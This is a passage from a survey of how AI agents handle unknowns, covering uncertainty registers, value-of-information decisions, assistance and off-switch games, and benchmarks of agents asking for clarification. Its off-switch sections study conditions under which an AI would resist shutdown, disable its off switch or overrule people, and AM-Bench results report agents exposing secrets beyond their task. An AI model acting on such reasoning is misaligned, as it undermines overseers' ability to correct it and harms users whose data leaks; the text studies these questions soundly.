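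A computer can check a property $p$ without listing the designs, which matters because 30 optional elements can give over a billion. It uses a logic solver to test whether $\Phi \land p$ can be true and whether $\Phi \land \neg p$ can. The property is undecided if both can be true, true if only the first can, and false if only the second can. Famelis and colleagues compared their approach with more traditional ways of handling uncertainty and tried it on open-source software. They concluded that keeping the uncertainty in the model added very little overhead.

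The engineer can also work backwards. If the company insists on the delay, adding $D$ to the formula leaves three designs. If the company decides against approval, only one design is left, so this decision also settles the other two steps.

Partial models suit an agent that has open questions about what to build and can list the options, but they don't help it decide which question to address first. Letier, Stefan and Barr addressed this problem in *Uncertainty, Risk, and Information Value in Software Requirements and Architecture* (2014). In their method, engineers give a range of probable values for each uncertain quantity, and a computer simulates many random cases to estimate the costs, benefits and risks of each design. The engineers shortlist the best designs, then calculate how much better their choice would turn out, on average, if they learned the value of a particular quantity before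 choosing.

Reducing a smaller uncertainty is often more useful than reducing the largest one. Suppose the company needs a second place for its backups and can either buy a server for \$10,000 or rent storage, which is equally likely to cost \$7,000 or \$12,000. Either way, it must also sort the old backups, which could cost anywhere from \$5,000 to \$50,000. If the company is going ahead anyway, a better estimate of the sorting cost won't help it choose, but a quote for the storage is worth up to \$1,000. Without a quote, the company would rent at an expected cost of \$9,500. With one, it would buy the server if the quote was \$12,000, and the expected cost would fall to \$8,500.

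Letier and colleagues demonstrated the method on a system for coordinating emergency response teams. The demonstration shows that the calculation is feasible for a realistic design, but not that teams who use it make better decisions. The results also can't be better than the engineers' estimates.

### Clarification markers in Spec Kit

Coding agents have brought specifications back into everyday use. With Spec Kit, an open-source toolkit GitHub released in 2025, a coding agent writes a specification, then a technical plan, then a list of tasks, and then the code. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) has the human look for gaps at each stage before the agent moves on. GitHub's website for the toolkit now lists 30 integrations and more than 96,000 stars (user bookmarks).

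Spec Kit's version of a TBD is a marker in the specification, such as `[NEEDS CLARIFICATION: how long must we keep customer records?]`. Kilo's guide *Spec-Driven Development* tells users to resolve the markers before they continue. An optional clarify step then looks for gaps that the first draft didn't mark. According to the *Spec Kit + Claude Code Usage Guide*, the agent checks the specification against ten categories of ambiguity and asks up to five questions, one at a time, starting with the most important and suggesting an answer to each.

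The agent writes each answer into the specification as soon as the user accepts it. In *speckit clarify*, a copy of the instructions for this step, the agent must also add a line with the question and final answer under a dated heading. Later readers can then see what the user decided and when, but the line has no field for who answered or what evidence the answer was based on.

Ordinary software can easily find the markers. skills.sh's *clarification phase*, a third-party version of the step, counts them with a one-line search command, and a harness could use the same command to block planning while any remain. By default, though, the rule is an instruction to the model. notex.nvim's *clarify.md* instructs the agent to finish clarifying before it plans, but lets it proceed with a warning if the user says they are skipping the step.

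Limits on questions save the user time but leave the agent to fill some gaps itself. The usage guide allows at most three markers in a specification. skills.sh always asks about security and privacy, but uses defaults for performance targets and technology choices and records the assumptions. Mintlify's documentation for the clarify step similarly prioritizes security and privacy decisions with legal implications, and leaves details such as logging formats for the planning stage.

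The retention period seems to have legal implications, so the clarify step should ask about it. But in late 2025, Spec Kit's instructions for writing the first draft gave data retention as an example of what *not* to ask about. The model was supposed to assume standard industry practice and list that as an assumption. The specification may therefore already contain a plausible retention period when the clarify step runs, which leaves the agent no obvious gap to ask about. The employee would have to notice it in the list of assumptions.

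Spec Kit's questions are also all for the user. It has no obvious place for a question that nobody can answer yet, such as whether tonight's copying job will succeed. That is reasonable for a specification, which describes what to build, but an agent needs to keep such questions open while it carries out a task.

### A lifecycle for uncertainty

Zhang, Yue and He (2026), in *Managing Uncertainty in LLM-based Multi-Agent System Operation*, propose a register for systems that are already running. Their example is a group of language-model agents that help doctors interpret ultrasound scans of the heart. One agent may treat a heart rate of 140 as an emergency when another knows that it is normal in a newborn, or a scan may lack a blood-flow measurement that the diagnosis needs. The agents enter each uncertainty in a shared register, where it moves between six states:

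| State | Meaning | Tonight's copying job |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | The system has noticed the uncertainty | The agent notes that the job may fail |
| Characterized | The system has recorded its type, scope and risk | It affects the deletion, and the risk is high |
| Mitigated | The system is working to reduce or contain it | The agent holds the deletion and schedules a check |
| Resolved | The evidence has made the risk acceptable | The log shows success and the new copy opens |
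| Escalated | A person or a higher-level agent takes over | The log is unclear, so an engineer investigates |
| Expired | Someone has decided despite the remaining uncertainty | The employee accepts the risk and orders the deletion |

Some of the names are misleading, since "mitigated" means work is still going on and "expired" has little to do with age. But the distinction between resolved and expired is valuable, because in a register with only "open" and "closed", an accepted risk looks the same as an answered question. Here the entry for an expired uncertainty links to the decision someone made despite it, so an investigator could later see that the employee knew the copy might be bad.

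Zhang and colleagues also distinguish between uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge and uncertainty in the world itself, and note that the second kind can turn into the first. Until tonight's job has run, the uncertainty about its result is in the world. After that, the agent lacks knowledge of the result until it reads the log. An agent that records which kind of uncertainty it faces can tell whether to investigate or wait.

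Each entry in the register has ten parts. Eight describe the uncertainty: its type, the parts of the system it affects, any related randomness that investigation can't remove, where the information came from and how long it is valid, the evidence so far, the confidence, the risk and a time limit. The other two list the uncertainties that this one depends on and those it affects. With these two lists, a program could trace one bad measurement to every conclusion it makes doubtful.

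This is a much richer record than a TBD entry, but it lacks two basic things, a list of possible answers and a field for an owner. The rules for changing states also provide a way back from "escalated" but not from "resolved", which is awkward if the new copy of the records turns out to be corrupt a week later.

When the system needs a person, it must show the open uncertainties, the evidence on each side, its own assumptions and the likely consequences, which is more useful than a button to approve or reject. The paper's abstract reports improved reliability in the heart-scan system, but the paper gives no measurements to support this, so the lifecycle is still an untested design.

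### How registers fail

Hardly anyone has tested whether registers of open issues improve projects. *Naming the pain in requirements engineering* (2017), a survey of 228 companies by Méndez Fernández and colleagues, found that incomplete or hidden requirements were the problem practitioners cited most. This shows that gaps are common, but it doesn't show that listing them helps. Katz concluded, partly from a simulation, that four changes to requirements management would together save space projects money. The changes included waiting until requirements are stable before imposing them on developers, but not keeping a register of TBDs.

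Yakemovic and Conklin (1990) described the closest thing to a direct test, a trial of IBIS by a software team at the computer company NCR. The team wrote down its issues, positions and arguments as it worked. When it reviewed these notes, it found mistakes in the design, and it estimated that finding them early had saved more than the exercise cost. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one team with no comparison group and relies on that team's own estimate of the savings.

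A register of open issues can go wrong when an entry has no owner, because everyone who sees the question can assume that someone else is dealing with it. Entries also go stale. If the employee tells a colleague in the corridor that the retention period is seven years and nobody updates the register, the agent keeps waiting and then asks again. After a few such cases, people stop trusting the register and then stop updating it.

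Managers can make this worse by counting entries. Katz reports that projects typically track the number of open TBDs and TBRs and plot how fast it falls. The graph helps managers spot a project that is falling behind, but the count drops whether someone replaces a TBD with the answer or a guess.

The most dangerous failure for an agent is a placeholder that turns into a requirement. Suppose the specification says "5 years (TBR)" and a programmer or coding agent copies the value into a settings file as `retention_years = 5`. Without the TBR mark, the deletion script that reads the file treats an estimate the same way as a legal rule. NASA guards against this by requiring engineers to confirm assumptions before they put the requirements under formal control. Software can guard against it more directly by storing the value with its status, e.g. `{years: 5, status: "unconfirmed"}`, and having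 the delete command reject unconfirmed values.

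## Deciding whether to investigate, ask, assume or wait

An agent with a good list of open questions still has to decide which to pursue. The standard measure for this in decision theory is the *value of information*, which is how much the expected result of a decision improves if the agent has the answer before deciding. The calculation that a storage quote was worth up to \$1,000 was an example. The idea goes back to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and to Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966).

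### The value of an answer

Let $b(\theta)$ be the probability that the agent gives to possibility $\theta$, and $U(\theta, a)$ the value of taking action $a$ if $\theta$ is true. If the agent acts now, the best it can expect is

$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\,U(\theta, a)$$

If it first asks question $q$ and gets answer $y$, its belief changes to $b_y$, and it chooses the best action for that belief. The value of the question is the average improvement over all the answers it might get:

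$$\mathrm{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y)\,V(b_y) - V(b)$$

In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) subtract a penalty for asking from the expected value of asking a question. Their agent keeps asking while any question's value exceeds its penalty, then acts.

Suppose the backup agent has settled its questions about retention and the copying job, and the only remaining question is whether the old backup holds the only copy of any customer records. The agent estimates a 5% chance that it does. Deleting a spare copy has a payoff of 10, deleting the only copy has a payoff of -1,000, and leaving the backup alone has a payoff of 0. Running a reliable scan reduces the payoff by 1.

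- Delete at once: $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 1000 = -40.5$
- Leave it: $0$
- Scan, then delete only if there is another copy: $0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 0 - 1 = 8.5$

Knowing the answer raises the agent's expected value by 9.5, and finding it out lowers it by 1. An agent that assumed another copy exists would be right 19 times out of 20, but it would still do badly because one mistake loses a hundred times as much as one success gains.

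If $p$ is the chance that the backup is the only copy, deleting it at once is worth $10(1-p) - 1000p = 10 - 1010p$, and scanning first is worth $10(1-p) - 1 = 9 - 10p$. Scanning is better than leaving the backup alone if $9 - 10p > 0$, which means $p$ is below 90%. It is better than deleting at once if $9 - 10p > 10 - 1010p$, which means $p$ is above 0.1%.

| Chance that this is the only copy | Delete at once | Leave it | Scan first |
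|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | **9.5** | 0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | −0.1 | 0 | **8.9** |
| 5% | −40.5 | 0 | **8.5** |
| 50% | −495 | 0 | **4.0** |
| 95% | −949.5 | **0** | −0.5 |

The agent is most uncertain at 50%, but the answer is worth only 5 there, compared with 9.5 at 5%. The answer is worth most, about 9.9, when the chance is just under 1%, because deleting and leaving then look equally good without a scan. A rule such as "investigate when you are less than 90% sure" would skip the scan at 5%, where it is badly needed. Dong and colleagues compared such confidence thresholds with their value-of-information method on tasks with different stakes, including guessing an animal for 1 point and diagnosing a disease for 10. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions without any tuning.

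A planner can leave a question unanswered if no answer would change its decision. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built 43 planning tasks in which a solver works out whether each missing fact matters. In one of them, a sweet factory has to choose a blend using out-of-date prices for glucose syrup and maltose. Correcting the glucose price lowers the best possible profit from \$3,250 to \$2,800 but leaves the best blend the same, so the planner has no reason to ask about it, even though the lower profit can make the price seem important. Correcting the maltose price does change the best blend.

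The agent should still keep such a question on its list, because the price could matter if the factory later considers a recipe without glucose.

### Five ways to respond

| Response | Suits an unknown when | Backup example |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The agent can find the answer itself for less than it is worth | Scan the other storage |
| Ask | Someone else knows, or has the right to decide | Ask about the retention period |
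| Wait | The answer will arrive anyway and delay is cheap | Read the job log in the morning |
| Plan for each answer | The agent can prepare a branch for each answer, or find an action that works for all of them | Move the backup to rented storage |
| Proceed on a recorded assumption | A mistake would be cheap to reverse and someone would notice it | Delete with a 48-hour delay |

Whether to investigate or ask depends partly on the kind of unknown. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent cannot settle what a user intended by looking things up, and that asking users about facts they may not know wastes the limited number of questions they will tolerate.

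Small changes to the backup figures can alter the best response. Suppose a free audit tonight will list every copy, but freeing the space tomorrow is worth only 7. Waiting is then worth $0.95 \times 7 = 6.65$, less than the 8.5 for scanning now. If scanning reduced the value by 4 instead of 1, it would be worth 5.5 and the agent should wait.

Now suppose the agent can move the backup to rented storage for 3, for a net gain of 7 whether or not another copy exists. With the scan's answer, the agent can expect $0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 7 = 9.85$, and without it 7, so the value of the answer falls from 9.5 to 2.85. An agent that looks for a safe action first will often have fewer questions worth asking.

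Proceeding on an assumption can also be the best choice. If deletion becomes final only after 48 hours, and someone is sure to notice missing records before then, the loss from deleting the only copy might be 15 instead of 1,000. Deleting at once is then worth $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 15 = 8.75$, slightly more than scanning first. The smaller loss depends on the agent recording its assumption, for example as "assumed that another copy exists; final on Thursday", so that a colleague knows what to check and by when. Without that note, nobody has a reason to look, and the loss may be 1,000.

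Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, built this trade-off into an agent called REVOIR. It estimates the value of asking and the value of acting now, including what it would learn from any correction by the user, and asks only if asking is worth more. They tested it on ambiguous questions with a simulated user. When the user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR asked fewer questions than the other methods in the comparison and needed fewer clarifications in total, counting corrections.

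REVOIR was also tested on household tasks, such as making breakfast for someone with unstated preferences. It satisfied 56% to 59% of the preferences when it had examples of other users to learn from. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. These users were simulated too, and real people may be slower to notice a mistake or less willing to correct it.

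Corrections are little help after an irreversible action. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that handing a decision to someone else is most valuable before the agent commits, and that its value may fall as side effects accumulate. The backup agent has to ask about retention early enough for the employee to reply before the disk is full.

### Questions that matter only together

REVOIR and the agent from Dong and colleagues both estimate the value of one question at a time, assuming the agent will act as soon as it has the answer. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues concede that this approach is short-sighted, and it can fail badly.

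Suppose the retention question is open again, with a 5% chance that the company must still keep the records, independent of whether another copy exists. Deleting them illegally would also lose 1,000. If the agent scans and finds another copy, deleting the backup still has a 5% chance of losing 1,000 and an expected value of −40.5, so the agent keeps the backup. It also keeps the backup if it finds no copy. The scan alone therefore has no value, and by the same reasoning neither does asking about retention alone. An agent that values the two questions separately pursues neither, so the disk fills up.

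Together, the two answers are worth $0.95 \times 0.95 \times 10 \approx 9.0$. If getting each answer reduces that value by 1 and the agent asks about retention only after finding another copy, the average reduction is 1.95 and the net gain is about 7.1.

Tang and colleagues found the same effect with a different measure, which needs no probabilities. Suppose a planner knows the facts in $S$ but not whether fact $h$ holds. The *regret* of not knowing $h$ is the loss it risks even with the safest plan:

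$$\Delta_h(S) = \min_x \max\{\ell(x;\theta_S),\ \ell(x;\theta_{S\cup\{h\}})\}$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss from plan $x$, from 0 for the best possible plan to 1 for one that nobody can carry out, and $\theta_S$ is the problem as it looks to someone who knows only the facts in $S$. One of their tasks is to plan door-to-door rides with two vehicles:

| Missing fact | Regret if the planner knows only the records | Regret if it knows every other missing fact |
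|---|---|---|
| No ride may last more than 25 minutes | 0 | 0.141 |
| Vehicle 1 must be back by 10:00, not 11:40 | 0.353 | 0.007 |
| Vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40 | 0 | 0 |

Knowing the ride limit helps only in combination with other facts, while knowing the deadline for vehicle 1 helps a great deal until the planner knows the rest. An agent therefore has to reassess the value of its remaining questions after each answer instead of ranking them once. Even that would not help the backup agent, because neither of its two questions has any value at the start.

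The backup agent needs to estimate the value of answering questions in groups, but ten questions form 1,023 possible groups. It could narrow these down using its open-question record, which lists the steps that depend on each question. For example, it could value all the questions that block the delete step as one group, then decide which to pursue first.

The agent may not know which questions would be informative. *Planning under Diagnostic Uncertainty* (Caplin, 2026) models decision-makers who have to learn this as they go. In one version of the model, success depends on finding a single decisive question, and in the other on keeping to the right sequence of questions.

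### The cost of asking and the risk of a wrong answer

Good proved in 1967 that an ideal agent never has a reason to refuse an answer if asking uses no time or other resources, because it can always ignore the answer and do what it would have done anyway. Neth (2025) explains in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the theorem assumes an agent that maximises expected value and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, or that might misread the evidence, can have good reason to avoid information even when getting it uses no resources.

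Questions burden the people who answer them, and that burden is hard to measure. Dong and colleagues apply a fixed penalty per question. In one of their experiments, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues base the penalty on length, with none up to a word limit and a penalty of 1 at twice the limit. A realistic penalty would also depend on what the person is doing. Asking the employee "Is this the only copy?" disrupts her little when she is at her desk and much more at three in the morning. People can also answer less carefully when they are asked questions often.

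Unreliable answers reduce the value of a question, and some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose the scan misses 10% of existing copies. The agent then sometimes keeps a backup that it could have deleted, and the value of scanning first falls from 8.5 to 7.55. Now suppose it misses nothing but sometimes mistakes a corrupt file for a good copy. If this happens in 10% of the cases in which the backup is the only copy, scanning first is worth

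$$0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 0.1 \times 1000 - 1 = 3.5$$

At an error rate of 17%, the test is worth nothing. Before relying on a test, an agent should therefore find out how often the test wrongly permits the dangerous action.

People's answers are also less complete than designers tend to assume. Tang and colleagues gave 19 people the facts a planning agent was missing and had them answer its questions over 79 sessions. When the agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without giving the fact that would correct it. A language model playing the same role with a simple prompt withheld the fact in only 7% of its replies. An agent that learned the value of asking from simulated users like this one would overestimate how much a single question to a real person would reveal.

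### When the unknown is what the user wants

Sometimes the missing fact is the user's goal. The employee who said "delete an old backup" may have meant the oldest one, the largest one, or any that nobody needs. An *assistance game* models this situation. A human and an assistant take turns acting and receive the same reward, which depends on a goal $\theta$ that only the human knows. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits Fern and colleagues (2014) and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016) with independently introducing the idea.

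The assistant treats everything the human does or says as evidence about the goal. After the human takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_{t-1}$, it updates its belief:

$$b_t(\theta) \propto b_{t-1}(\theta)\,\pi(a_t \mid s_{t-1}, \theta)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that a person with goal $\theta$ would do or say this. The same words can therefore be stronger evidence from one person than from another. The employee's silence about exceptions suggests that there are none if she always mentions them, but it suggests very little if she often forgets. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls this dependence on the human's whole strategy a distinctive feature of assistance games.

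Once the assistant has a fixed model of the human, the game becomes a POMDP in which the goal is part of the hidden state, which makes it computationally hard to solve. REVOIR reduces this difficulty by considering only a handful of possible goals, which a language model proposes and weights. *The Oversight Game* describes *AssistanceZero* (2025) as the first scalable method for solving assistance games, and reports that it gave effective help in the building game Minecraft with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals. *AssistanceZero* argues that assistance games could remove incentives for deception that arise when developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers.

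*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient learning algorithms for a human and an assistant who play together repeatedly. It measures how far their total reward falls short of a set fraction of what the best joint strategy would have earned. The theory is useful, but it requires the human to follow an algorithm too, which the employee won't do.

### The off-switch game

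*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) uses a small assistance game to study whether an AI system would let a person switch it off. A robot considers an action worth $U$ to the human. The human knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

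A rational human allows the action only if $U$ is at least 0. Waiting is therefore worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)]$, and the better of the other two choices is worth $\max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$. Since $\max(U,0)$ can never be less than $U$ or less than 0,

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \ \geq\ \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be positive or negative. This is the value of information again, because the human's decision shows whether $U$ is positive. If the employee knew whether another copy existed, asking her to approve the deletion would be worth $0.95 \times 10 = 9.5$ before costs, the same as a reliable scan.

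A robot that is certain of $U$ gains nothing by waiting, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recommend building systems that are uncertain about their objectives. They also warn against too much uncertainty, since a robot that has no idea what people want can't do anything useful for them.

### Mistaken people and mistaken models

The result assumes that the human never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the counterexample of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. If the robot's belief about $U$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they show that its incentive to wait is

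$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(\text{correction})$$

Here $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly the human becomes more likely to allow the action as $U$ rises, and a correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The robot has good reason to wait if it is uncertain and the human's choices depend closely on $U$. In the toddler example, the car is already certain that it should drive safely to school, and the child's choices depend little on whether the car is doing so.

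Even a small rate of human error can be enough to make a confident robot act without asking. In Neth's example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking first has an expected value of 40.5 if her answers are always reliable. If more than about 1.2% of her answers are misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking.

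One reply is that an assistant should sometimes overrule a person who is wrong. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Milli and colleagues that when people make mistakes, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions. Neth accepts that overruling them is reasonable if the assistant started with sensible probabilities. But the off-switch game was meant to spare designers from specifying exactly what people want, and specifying the right starting probabilities is presumably just as hard.

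Neth also notes that Good's theorem gives the assistant a reason to hear Alice's answer, but not to obey it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise concludes that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, Freedman and Gleave show that the result can also fail if the game is repeated or the human's feedback has a cost.

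A perfectly rational human may still lack information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an agent that has to delete some files with a piece of code. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

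| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits for approval, the human should approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the average rises to 1.75. If the agent can tell the human which kind of code it has, the human can approve only the two good combinations, and the average rises to 2. An approval request should therefore include what the agent has found out. However, Garber and colleagues warn that the best strategy can involve less deference when communication is limited than when there is no communication.

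The agent's model of what people want may also be wrong. Carey (2017) shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a programmer's error in the reward function can remove the incentive to obey a shutdown command. Suppose the backup agent's designers forgot that illegal deletion carries a penalty. Once the agent finds a second copy, its model contains no case in which $U$ is negative, so it expects no benefit from asking for approval. Carey suggests looking for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified module works correctly.

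### An agent that has finished learning

In the off-switch game, the robot defers only as long as it can learn something from the human's decision. Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Eliezer Yudkowsky, call this the problem of *fully updated deference*. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that thinks people want one of blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer rushes to switch it off, and the AI concludes that blue was wrong. If it let itself be switched off, people, who know what they want, would presumably pursue it themselves, but by its own standards the AI would do better to stay on, find out which of the other two is right, and make as many of those as it can. If people want none of the three, no amount of learning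 will correct the AI's mistake.

Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, replied that an AI could become certain of such a bad goal only if its designers had given every better goal a probability of zero. If they left out people's exact goal but included one that was 0.1% different, people would still get at least 99.9% of the value. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops asking when the benefit of more information no longer outweighs the downsides of getting it, which can happen long before it is certain. He thought any learning rule that anyone can currently write down would end up far from what people value.

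Astral Codex Ten concludes that the disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that it can't correct. Russell's reply shows that the paperclip AI's trouble comes from its starting probabilities, but not that anyone knows how to choose good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also noted that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

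The backup agent has a mild version of this problem. To spare the employee pointless questions, it stops asking when, according to its own model, no answer would change the decision. If that model leaves out court orders, the agent will stop asking even when the employee could have told it about one.

Another approach is to make deference independent of the agent's uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent five separate objectives in strict order of priority, with deference to people first and the task last, and proves that such an agent defers in the game that Garber and colleagues studied. In the file-deletion example, always waiting would lower the average payoff from 1.75 to 1. A harness can apply this principle more simply by blocking every deletion until a person approves it, whatever the agent has calculated. The employee will then have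 to read some requests that the agent's figures wouldn't justify.

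## What language-model agents do when information is missing

An agent can weigh whether to ask, investigate or wait only if it notices that it lacks a fact. To test whether LLM agents notice, researchers usually take a task that an agent can complete, remove some of the information and see what the agent does.

Some experiments remove a detail from the request, such as which old backup the employee means. Others hide facts about the environment, such as whether a second copy exists. The two can overlap, because a detail missing from the request may be in a file the agent can read.

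### Gaps in the request

*AM-Bench* has 48 practical tasks, such as setting directory permissions and writing reports from access logs. Each task has one complete version and six in which information about the goal (what to produce), the context (which inputs and sources to use) or the constraints (what the agent may not do) is either ambiguous or missing. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses, for 20,160 runs. Automatic checks tested whether the agent had completed the intended task and obeyed the intended constraints, including any that the request left out.

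| Gap | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both | Asked for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% |
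| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% |

On average, goal gaps cut completion by 57.2 percentage points. Constraint gaps cut it by only 2.1 points but cut compliance by 73.0 points. Context gaps led to the longest runs, probably because the agents spent time finding and comparing possible sources.

The zero for missing constraints looks worse than it is, because no agent can knowingly obey a rule that nobody has mentioned. Still, the agents did things that a careful employee would have asked about. When GLM-5.3 ran in the Codex harness with the constraints missing, 95% of its runs exposed secrets or internal data, compared with under 1% when the request was complete. The finished work may show no sign of such behavior. In one task with an ambiguous constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to write a report from access logs, and in some runs it also opened secret material that it didn't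 need. Its 12 reports, from runs with and without the ambiguity, were byte-for-byte identical.

Agents asked most often when the goal was missing and least often when a constraint was missing. A missing goal is hard to overlook because the agent has nothing definite to do, whereas a request that omits a prohibition still looks complete. Vague wording can also hide missing information, and agents asked less than half as often about an ambiguous goal as about a missing one. *LHAW* similarly reports that phrases like "the file" often lead agents to make a confident but wrong assumption, while deleting the detail may help them notice that it is missing.

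An agent may leave a task unfinished without asking for the missing information. When the goal was missing, GLM-5.3 in Codex obeyed the constraints but left the task incomplete in 112 of 141 runs, and it asked for clarification in only 55 of those 112. In one of the 55, the agent read the policy on directory permissions, then asked which permissions to set before it changed anything.

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so a run in which the agent sensibly stopped to ask usually counted as incomplete. *AM-Bench* therefore estimates what answers would have achieved. It replaces the result of each run in which the agent asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version of the task:

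$$J^{\text{clar}} = (1 - C)J + CF$$

Here $C$ is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, $J$ is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and $F$ is the average success with the complete request. By this estimate, success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% with a missing goal, but only from 0% to 3.2% with a missing constraint. With answers, about 65% of the missing-constraint runs in which the agent asked would have succeeded, so the gain is small mainly because agents rarely asked. The estimate is optimistic because it assumes that any question gets the agent everything the request left out, whereas real people often answer only part of what an agent needs to know.

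How often agents asked also depended on the harness, even though all four harnesses ran the same models. Agents asked in 26.6% of runs with missing information in NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. A model's success on complete requests was a poor predictor of its success when information was missing. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest success rates on complete requests and the lowest on incomplete ones.

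### Research reports built on guesses

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. To learn what users omit, they collected 203 queries that three junior researchers had reworded after an unsatisfactory answer. The original queries often lacked the scope of the question, precise technical terms, or preferences about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed or blurred the same kinds of detail in queries from three benchmarks, without telling the agents that a query might be incomplete.

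This is how the agents responded to queries that had lost all the details of these kinds. The ranges cover the three benchmarks.

| Agent | Asked the user | Stated an assumption | Showed no awareness of a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2–1.0% | 12.6–51.0% | 48.0–87.2% |
| GPT-5.4 with search tools | 12.6–18.1% | 7.6–32.6% | 54.7–74.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.5–2.0% | 6.0–18.0% | 80.0–92.8% |

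When a query lacked only one kind of detail, no agent asked in more than 9.5% of runs on any benchmark. In 19 of the 27 combinations of agent, benchmark and missing detail, the agent never asked.

On one benchmark, the reports' scores for meeting the user's original needs fell by 60% to 65% when all the details were removed from the queries. For example, one query was about using an inhaled drug to control bleeding after tonsil surgery. Without the mention of surgery, the report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. For the two agents that cited sources, the citations supported the claims about as often as they did with the full queries, so checking them wouldn't have revealed the problem.

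The figures for "no awareness" probably overstate how often an agent missed something it could have noticed. Without the mention of surgery, the query is still a complete question about bleeding, and nothing in it indicates that the user had surgery in mind. *LHAW* tries to avoid this problem by discarding altered tasks that have become different tasks.

The agents' searches are more direct evidence that they were guessing. When details were missing, the search queries usually contained more words that did not come from the user, earlier searches or the documents the agent had found. Wen and colleagues attribute such words to what the model learned in training. If they are right, many of these words reflect small, unstated assumptions, although part of the increase may occur because the user's query contains fewer words to copy.

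In three of four comparisons, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports that showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the gaps agents failed to notice may have been mild enough for a plausible guess to work, so the result doesn't show that stating assumptions makes reports worse.

### What a question gains

*LHAW* has 285 incomplete versions of tasks from three benchmarks, and gives agents a tool to question a simulated user, a language model that knows the missing details. To measure how much each gap matters, its pipeline runs agents on the incomplete task several times. A gap is critical if the agents always fail and harmless if they always fill it in correctly.

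The results below cover tasks that use many software tools (MCP-Atlas) and repairs to real code (SWE-Bench Pro). A model succeeds on a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeds.

| Model | Asked (tools) | Success without and with the user (tools) | Asked (code) | Success without and with the user (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% → 74% | 81% | 69% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% → 78% | – | – |
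| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% → 71% | 11% | 79% → 79% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% → 72% | 12% | 69% → 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% → 65% | 0% | 73% → 72% |

These models are about a year old, but the results are still useful. Every model gained a lot by asking questions on the tool tasks. Most models seldom asked on the code tasks, perhaps partly because code often contains clues to the missing detail. But GPT-5.2 gained 22 points on the code tasks by asking, so the other models probably missed chances to ask useful questions.

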